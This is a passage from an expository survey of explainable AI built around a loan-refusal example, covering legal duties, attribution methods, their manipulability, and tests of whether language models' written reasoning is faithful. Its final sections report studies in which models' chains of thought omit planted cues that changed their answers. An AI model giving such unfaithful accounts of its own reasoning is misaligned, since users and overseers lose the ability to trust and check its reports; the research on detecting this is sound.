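*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roles but rates the typical knowledge of each. It rates developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field, bankers and doctors the other way round, and customers and patients low on both. Its ratings are a reasonable default for a form letter, when the lender doesn't know who will read it, but they would be wrong for an applicant who works as an accountant. A reader's knowledge and aims are a better guide than their role to how an explainer should word an explanation. Roles still matter because they identify who controls the model and who lives with its decisions, and those people may want different things.

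### Explanation as shared work

Inside an organisation, an explanation usually passes through several people. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, divides them into model builders, model breakers and model consumers, whose tasks vary as a model moves from conception to deployment. At a lender, a developer might explain the extra 20 points to a product manager, who questions the figure and then writes guidance for the loan officers. An error could enter the applicant's letter at any of these stages without anyone intending to mislead.

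Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, uses two case studies to derive ten ways of organising work with AI in predictive maintenance (forecasting when machines will need repair). Adopting AI often required specialists to interpret its output together, adapt their workflows and refine the rules for improving the system. Herrmann also stresses that departments have differing interests, and that management's rules take effect only as far as staff adopt them in their everyday work. A lender could tell its officers to check the income and debt entries before every refusal, but busy officers might skip the check. The case studies support the view that interpreting a model is shared work, but they concern how organisations use AI in general and do not measure what happens to an explanation on its way to a customer.

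### When interests conflict

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants the most helpful explanation, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and explainee have opposing interests. Their standard adversarial example is a refused loan. The lender knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to give one that is hard to challenge. Tomsett and colleagues note that the lender may also worry that applicants who understand the model well will game it.

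If a lender in this position fears a complaint that its treatment of income disadvantages a protected group, it can leave income out of the explanation and truthfully write that a modest debt would have led to approval.

The lender can also choose how to rank the three faults. If it starts with a faultless applicant and adds one fault at a time, the missed payment has the largest effect, 20 points compared with 10 for each of the others. If it starts with the actual applicant and removes one fault at a time, low income and high debt have the largest effects, 30 points each compared with 20 for the missed payment. A lender that wanted to blame the missed payment in its letter could use the first method, and its calculation would be correct.

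A lender has more explanations to choose from when the model uses more features. In the German Credit Dataset, which describes each applicant by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual under a common type of black-box model. A lender can also change its explanations by changing the model. For a typical individual, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that held for one type of model also held for another type that reached the same decision. Some methods compare the applicant with a reference group, and in a constructed example, changing the group shifted almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

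Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box generally has no single true reason for a decision, so post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose when the parties' interests conflict. This is too pessimistic for a small model. If a loan refusal letter says that either a normal income or a modest debt would have been enough, it can cover every change to a single factor that would have reversed the decision, which leaves the lender little room to choose what to mention. But no letter can usefully list a hundred such changes. Their experiments on public datasets show how much discretion a lender would have, but not how often real lenders exploit it.

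Bordt and colleagues favour having an outside examiner test the model directly. An examiner needs permission to run the model to check whether explanations match it, and with that permission can look for discrimination without reading the explanations. Testing the loan table would take eight runs. With a larger model, the examiner could submit invented applicants and compare approval rates between groups. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that examiners have limited resources and that researchers still have to establish what such tests can reveal. Direct testing also protects applicants mainly as a group, so the individual applicant still needs to know whether to pay off the debt.

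Bordt and colleagues see no way to remove the lender's discretion except to forbid black boxes and require readable or otherwise constrained models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. Even a readable model limits the lender only if someone outside the company can read it.

A regulator could also fix the form of the explanation in advance, such as by requiring lenders to list each entry that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been changed. This would produce the right letter for the loan applicant and rule out one that blamed the missed payment. It would work less well for some other models. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals that changed only one variable for a linear model, but none for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two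 models had similarly low error, so a lender could avoid the rule by choosing a different model.

### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, responsible for explaining. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 gives them the right to contest many such decisions. When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation.

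In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

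The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, and the system's complexity would not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. A lender could comply in this way by telling the loan applicant what a modest debt would have changed. The ruling requires the explanation to reflect what the company did, but it does not settle which of many true alternatives the company should mention.

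The ruling gives examiners more access than it gives applicants. A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot bar access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the customer herself to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not require that list.

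Article 86 of the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a system, even if another company built it. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provision, the article is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it can cover a loan officer's decision based on the model's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness is high-risk.

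The date from which applicants can rely on Article 86 is less clear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recent amendments moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies them, has been postponed. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until 2 December 2027.

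In the United States, the duty is specific to credit and much older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must send an adverse-action notice, which either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the rule, a lender can select reasons from a credit score by comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. In the loan table, everyone who only just qualifies, with a risk of 40, has a missed payment too, so the first comparison leaves income and debt as the reasons. The second could put the missed payment first if missed payments are rare among all applicants while low incomes and high debts are common.

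## Methods that derive an explanation from a model

A lender can meet a duty to explain only if someone can find out what its model did with the applicant's data. If the model is a table of eight rows, a loan officer can do this by reading it. For a larger model, the explainer is usually an algorithm, and the methods it can use depend on its access to the model.

An explainer with *query access* can submit any input and record the output, but can't see the steps in between. An explainer with access to the model's *internals* can also use its parameters and intermediate calculations. In a neural network, for example, it can calculate the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides the popular methods for explaining single predictions into those that alter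 the input and record the effect and those that use gradients. Query access is enough to explain any type of model, but an explanation may take thousands of queries. Access to the internals can make the same calculation faster. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) offers one version of its method that needs only queries and another that works backwards through the layers of a neural network.

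### Local surrogates

Researchers call a simple imitation of a complex model, the kind that Rudin criticises, a *surrogate*. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, measure its success by treating the black box's outputs as the correct answers and counting how well the surrogate reproduces them. For the loan table, the best linear fit to all eight rows is

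risk ≈ 5 + 20L + 20D + 20M

where each letter is 1 if the applicant has the fault and 0 otherwise. This surrogate accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.92) and misses each of them by exactly 5 points. Yet it gets two of the eight decisions wrong. For a missed payment combined with either a low income or a high debt, it predicts 45, which is over the lender's line of 42, whereas the model gives 40 and the lender approves. A surrogate can therefore imitate the scores well and still mislead an applicant about the decision.

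LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, tries to be accurate only near the input in question. It describes the input in terms a person can follow, such as the presence or absence of each word in a text. It then switches some of these components off at random, runs the model on each altered version, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. Formally, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

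loss(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the experiments on text, the penalty rules out any surrogate that uses more than a set number of words. The loss adds up the surrogate's squared errors over the sampled inputs z, weighted by their closeness to the original input x:

loss = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose that, for the applicant with all three faults, each changed entry divides a row's weight by nine. The fit then gives 28 points each to low income and high debt, 20 to the missed payment, and an intercept of about −6. This surrogate gets all eight decisions right and correctly gives the missed payment the least importance of the three. Its risk estimates are useless far from the applicant, since it predicts a risk of −6 per cent for someone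 with no faults. If all rows have equal weight, the three faults tie, so whether the applicant learns that income and debt matter more depends on the width the explainer chooses. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users choose the width by rule of thumb.

LIME can still expose a bad model. In one test by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, switching patches of the image on and off won't reveal the reason. A linear surrogate will also fail if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, so they suggest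 estimating the surrogate's error on the sampled inputs and showing it to the user.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For the loan, the calculation starts with an applicant who has no faults, adds the three faults one at a time, and records how much each one raises the risk. It repeats this for all six possible orders and takes the average. Low income adds 10 points if it comes before high debt and 30 if it comes after, so its average is 20. High debt also averages 20, because it adds 10 points before low income and 30 after. The missed payment adds 20 points in every order. Each fault therefore has a Shapley value of 20, and the three values plus the starting risk of 10 add up to the applicant's score of 70.

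In general, for n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. For low income, the sets are the empty set, D alone, M alone, and D and M together. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding low income to them raises the output by 10, 30, 10 and 30 points.

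Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered all explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, a class that includes LIME's linear surrogates. They proved that only Shapley values have three properties within this class. The numbers must add up to the output (*local accuracy*). A feature that is absent must get zero (*missingness*). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall (*consistency*). They also found weights for LIME's regression that make it produce Shapley values. With these weights, the surrogate for the loan becomes 10 plus 20 points for each fault, which is exact for applicants with no faults or all three. It predicts 50 for low income with a missed payment, so it still gets the same two decisions wrong.

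The calculation gives a different result when applied to the decision instead of the score. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, adding the missed payment doesn't change the output in any order, so its Shapley value is 0. Low income and high debt get 0.5 each, because whichever of the two comes later causes the refusal. A letter that used the score's values to explain the decision would present three equal reasons, although one of them made no difference. This mistake is easy to make because, according to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, SHAP values are normally calculated from the score even when the model's purpose is to classify.

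The number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature, so software for larger models estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. The software also needs a way to represent the features left out of a combination, since most models can't run with a blank entry.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation doesn't divide the output among the features. It gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the version that Günther and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, the search looks for the change v that solves

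minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

where c is the decision and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. If every changed entry in the loan application counts as 1, the search has three candidates of size 1. Only a normal income and a modest debt flip the decision, so there are two equally small solutions, and a program that returns only one of them is choosing for the applicant.

The smallest change may also be useless, so developers often add constraints. A *plausibility* constraint limits the search to people who could exist, which rules out a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. An *actionability* constraint fixes entries the applicant can't change, such as age, and can treat difficult changes as larger. If the applicant has no prospect of a higher income, the search will return only the modest debt. This is better advice for the next application, but it can make the current decision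 harder to contest, because it hides the role of the income entry, which the applicant may need to check for errors.

*GFGE* includes hybrid methods that use SHAP values to guide a counterfactual search. The choice of explanandum matters here too, because SHAP values for the decision immediately rule out the missed payment, while those for the score give no reason to try the debt first.

Practical programs search by trial and error and may not find the smallest change. Günther and colleagues call any input that gets the other decision a *weak* counterfactual, and the nearest such input a *strong* one. The difference matters when the entries are amounts instead of yes-or-no faults. An applicant can learn from a strong counterfactual that every smaller change would have failed, while a weak one only gives the decision at a single point. If a lender writes that it would have approved a debt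 of €5,000, the applicant will assume that it would have accepted €4,900 too. Günther and colleagues show a random forest in which this kind of assumption fails, because the decision reverses again a tiny distance from the counterfactual.

### Examples and concepts

Example-based methods explain an output by pointing to other cases. They may show the most similar past borrowers, a *prototype* that represents a whole group, or the training records that most influenced the output. One technique for finding these records, the *influence function*, estimates how the output would change if a given record had been left out of the training data. A developer could use it to trace the extra 20 points for low income with high debt to particular past loans. A similar borrower whom the lender also refused is much less useful to the applicant, because two people with the same three faults don't show which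 of the faults mattered.

Concept-based methods search a network's internal activity for ideas that people recognise, so they need access to the internals. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect one such idea in that activity. If the lender used a neural network, a probe might detect "financial strain", meaning low income and high debt together. This would show that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to produce the score. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a list of ideas in advance. It learns a large set of candidate features and is trained to rebuild the network's activity from a few of them at a time.

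*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc attribution to inputs, concepts or training data can succeed but is not guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards only prediction and does not tie the network's output to variables that people can interpret. This argument supports building such variables in from the start, as Rudin recommends, but it does not show how often post-hoc methods fail in practice.

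### Baselines and unrealistic queries

The loan calculation gave each fault 20 points because it compared the applicant with someone who had no faults. Researchers call this point of comparison the *baseline*, and other baselines give different results.

| Baseline | Its risk (%) | L | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with no faults | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An applicant with only a low income | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
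| The average of all eight rows | 35 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10 |

A lender whose customers mostly have low incomes could reasonably choose the second baseline, and income would then disappear from the explanation. The choice of baseline also mattered in experiments with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found that a baseline of zeros generally did worse than a baseline of minimum values. They add that nobody can tell in advance which one to use without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, concerns the same problem in methods that cover parts of an image, whose results depend on how the explainer covers them. It cites a recommendation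 to choose a baseline that suits the explanation's purpose.

That recommendation is sound, because a baseline serves the same purpose as Lipton's foil. The first row of the table answers "why 70 and not 10?", and the second explains why this applicant has a higher risk than someone with a low income and no other faults. Neither is wrong, but if an explanation omits its baseline, the reader has to guess which question it answers.

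Unrealistic queries are harder to deal with. To find out what the model would do without a feature, an explainer usually replaces that feature's value and keeps the rest. Lundberg and Lee note that this common shortcut assumes that features are independent. Suppose that, among the lender's real customers, everyone with a low income has a high debt and everyone with a high debt has a low income. Four rows of the table then describe nobody, but the Shapley calculation still uses them. The lender could change their figures so that low income adds 40 points and debt adds nothing:

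| Row that describes no customer | Original risk (%) | Altered risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 20 | 50 |
| D | 20 | 10 |
| L and M | 40 | 70 |
| D and M | 40 | 30 |

Every real customer would get the same score as before, but the Shapley values of the applicant's score would change from 20 each to 40 for income, 0 for debt and 20 for the missed payment. By altering the rows the other way round, the lender could shift the 40 points to debt and hide its use of income. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier work in which models built to deceive fooled LIME and SHAP. Günther and colleagues prove, for the functions they consider, that when two features are always equal, the recipient can learn nothing from SHAP values about how the model treats real cases, because someone can change the values by altering the model only where there are no data.

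Explainers can avoid impossible applicants by averaging only over realistic ones, as Lundberg and Lee's original definition requires, but features then get credit for being correlated with others. In the altered table, this approach would divide the credit equally between income and debt, although the altered model ignores debt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers that found the same fault, with irrelevant features receiving large attributions. The choice depends on what is being explained. Unrealistic queries are necessary for finding out which entries the program uses, but not for finding out what the entries indicate about real borrowers.

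### Instability and disagreement

LIME samples its altered inputs at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same output. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the samples made LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook. More queries reduce the noise, and an explainer that can run the model on all eight rows of the loan table avoids it entirely. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives theoretical support for methods that work by removing features, deriving limits on how far their attributions can change when the model changes slightly.

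Different methods can also disagree about the same output, even when none of them involves chance.

| Method applied to the loan | L | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, equal weights | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Linear fit, weight falling ninefold per change | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Gradient of the model's rule | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients from no faults | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley values of the score | 20 | 20 | 20 |
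| Shapley values of the decision | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

(The two gradient rows treat each fault as a quantity that can vary between 0 and 1.)

Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign, not about the exact numbers. The researchers based six measures of disagreement on these concerns and used them to compare six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words the same rank. For images, the results depended on whether the methods explained patches or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP largely agreed about patches, with a rank correlation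 of 0.90. For pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that most reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. It advises checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same units and share a baseline before treating a difference as an error. The loan example supports this view, because the gradient describes small changes around the applicant, while Integrated Gradients covers the whole path from an applicant with no faults. But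 the reply doesn't help the practitioners in Krishna's study decide which quantity they need.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between explanations to how methods fill in missing features and how they treat interactions between features. It then divides the inputs into regions where the explanations agree. In the loan table, income alone defines the regions. Among people with low incomes, a high debt always adds 30 points and a missed payment always adds 20. Among everyone else, a high debt adds 10 and a missed payment adds 20. Within each group, every method in the table that explains the score would give the same two numbers.

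Explanations can also be unstable when everyone agrees on a method, because different models can make the same predictions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the models' top three features differed by at least one, and in 8 per cent they had none in common. On census data, a person's sex could be among the top three features for one model but not for another that made the same prediction, so an audit's outcome could depend on which model the company happened to choose. These differences come from the models, not from errors by the explainer. A lender can still explain its own model faithfully, but the explanation should not be read as a fact about the applicant.

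*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The proof has been checked by computer in the formal language Lean. The original and altered loan tables illustrate the conflict, since they give the same score as each other for every real customer, but only one ranks income above debt. The paper proposes combining the results from many models and leaving some features tied. For the loan, this would mean reporting that income and debt together drove the score, without ranking one above the other.

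### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test for explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a classification. The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and produced new maps at each stage. This erased what the network had learned, so its maps should have changed too. In the loan example, if the program's letters still give the missed payment as the reason after the lender has scrambled the figures in the table, the letters do not depend on those figures.

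Plain gradients passed the test, since their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps after randomisation as before. These resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Maps from Integrated Gradients kept the visible outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the values changed. In another test, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels still produced some plausible-looking maps, so people can't judge a saliency map by its appearance.

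Later work accepted that explanations should depend on the model but questioned Adebayo's test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images combined several objects and the network was trained to classify only one of them. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that random noise gets excellent scores because it always changes. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, for example, the grass should stay unimportant. When they covered parts of images with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, the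 reverse of their ranking in Adebayo's test.

The test is therefore better for flagging suspect methods than for ranking them, and some researchers now use it this way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it as a complementary check on new attribution methods and acknowledges Binder's criticisms.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to concept-based methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values or kept close to random starting points. On activity from a language model, the partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for how well their features could be used to edit the model's behaviour, against 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four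 autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. These results show that good scores on the usual measures are weak evidence that the features are real, but not that the features people have found in language models are meaningless, since even the partly random versions underwent some training.

### Impossibility results

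Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether people can learn what they want to know from attributions, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A *complete* method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. A *linear* method treats each feature on its own if the model is a sum of separate feature effects.

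Suppose a user has to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near a particular input. For example, the output may rise as income rises, or it may fall. The *sensitivity* of the user's test is its chance of detecting one behaviour when it is present, and the *specificity* is its chance of not reporting that behaviour when the other is present, both measured on the worst case among the possible models. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each. The theorem states that if the user relies only on a complete and linear attribution, and the possible models are varied enough,

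specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. The proof works by building models to order. Completeness makes the attribution depend on the baseline, which may be far from the input in question. By bending the model in that distant region, one can give it any attribution without changing its behaviour near the input.

The loan table has too few possible inputs for the theorem to apply, but it can illustrate the idea. Consider another lender whose model starts at 10 and adds 20 for each fault, with no interaction. An applicant with all three faults has a risk of 70 and Shapley values of 20 each, the same as at the first lender. Paying off the debt lowers the risk to 40 at the first lender, which then grants the loan, but only to 50 at the second, which still refuses. The Shapley values are correct for both lenders, but an applicant who receives only these values, the baseline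 and the score cannot tell which lender they are dealing with, or whether paying off the debt would get them a loan.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could be used to tell which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the questions were about small changes and the models were fairly simple. On images, every method was close to guessing. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect better than the worst case from LIME and gradients on tabular data, the kind a lender uses, but little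 reason to expect it from SHAP.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This works for the loan, where three queries are enough to find the effect of removing each fault, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together. For a test of whether a model is sensitive to a watermark covering ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90 per cent of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly.

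Günther and colleagues extended the argument to other methods in work they revised in November 2026. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some way the model might treat other cases that the output alone doesn't rule out. For models of unlimited complexity, they prove that gradients, SHAP values and weak counterfactuals are uninformative, and that collecting any finite number of them doesn't help. *Anchors*, if-then rules that hold for most or all of the cases they cover, are also uninformative if they have exceptions. All these methods become informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, such as a decision tree of limited depth. Strong counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions are informative even for complex models, because they guarantee the decision for a whole region. The theorems cover tabular data, and the researchers leave text and language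 models to future work. They still regard local explanations as useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

To remedy this, they propose giving the recipient some information about the model along with the explanation. In the loan example, suppose the lender writes to the applicant that a modest debt would have led to approval, that a normal income would have as well, and that a clean payment record would not. Without further information, each statement gives the decision for one row of the table. If the lender adds that an extra fault never improves an applicant's chances, approval with a low income and a missed payment implies approval with either fault alone or with none. In the same way, the statement about income implies approval with high debt alone. Together with the refusal, this is enough for the applicant to work out the lender's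 decision in all eight rows.

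## When a language model explains itself

The methods in the previous section test a model from outside, but a language model can also answer questions about its own output, in sentences an applicant can read. Suppose the lender replaces its table with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision, matching the table in all eight cases. It declines the applicant with all three faults and, when asked why, replies, "Mainly because of your missed payment." This repeats the loan officer's mistake, which is harder to suspect now that the explainer and the model are the same system.

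### Written reasoning, later reasons and translated activity

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. They produce text one small piece (a *token*) at a time, each depending on the text before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. A chain of thought is faithful if the answer depends on its steps and it omits nothing else that determined the answer. Researchers can check the first condition by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. The second is harder to check because the text does not show what it omits.

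An explanation the model gives after answering, like the reply about the missed payment, cannot have influenced the answer. It is faithful only if it names the factors that did.

Another model can also produce an account by translating the first model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, into words. To explain the output, the account must describe information that the activations contain and that affected the output. The probe for "financial strain" in the previous section could detect information that is in the activations but did not affect the output.

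### Planted cues

A *hint test* lets a researcher compare a model's explanation with a known cause of its decision. Suppose a model approves a loan for an applicant with a low income and a missed payment. The researcher adds a line to the file, "The branch manager expects us to decline this one," and runs the model again. If the model now declines the loan, the added line made the difference. An explanation that cites only the income and the missed payment is unfaithful, because both were in the file when the model approved the loan. A language model's output is partly random, so researchers run each version of the file many times and compare how often the model declines.

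An explanation can also attribute the decision to a cue that made no difference. If the manager's line is in the file of the applicant with all three faults, the model would have declined the application anyway, so an explanation that gives the line as the reason is wrong. A good test therefore includes both cases where the cue changes the decision and cases where it doesn't.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cue, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that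 reason at length before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

Reasons that a model gives after answering do little better. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used posts in which people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, with the user's opinion added, and exam questions with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. When the user's opinion had changed the verdict of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it cited that opinion as a reason in 1 per cent of cases. On the exam questions, it cited the cue in 9 per cent. The figures for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were 0 and 38 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations as an outside observer, cited the user's opinion every time, whether or not it had mattered, and so would have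 scored perfectly on a test that counted only missed cues.

Hint tests show that a model's explanation can omit a decisive cause, but they don't measure how often this happens when nobody has planted a hint. A planted hint is also short and easy to spot. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method for making written reasoning more faithful gained 35 points in hint tests and only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

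### Changing the cause that an account names

Any explanation of the form "because of the missed payment" predicts what would happen without the missed payment, so researchers can test it by editing the prompt, even if they don't know the true cause. Karvonen and colleagues used this principle to build an automated procedure called CHIVE. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments that each change the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

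In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made no difference, and a comment explaining what the parameters did helped only slightly. The names "max" and "min" apparently led Gemma to give the wrong range even though it traced the arithmetic correctly step by step.

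The same procedure revealed unfaithful written reasoning in Qwen3-8B. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity may have helped, but the reasoning didn't mention the show's position on the list, which had a larger effect.

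In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of those its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When the request used a fictional name instead, only 3 of 30 responses portrayed the character as seeking peace. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, which a reader could not have learned from its reasoning.

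Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, not on the investigator's explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves the rate by at most 15. They discard the cases in between, and for their main results they also exclude edits that change several things at once.

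Single edits can still miss a cause when the remaining causes are enough to produce the same result. If the lender's cutoff were 40 instead of 42, removing any one of the applicant's three faults would not change the refusal, so the test would wrongly suggest that none of them mattered. The investigator would have to remove two at a time to detect their effect.

### A penalty on written reasoning

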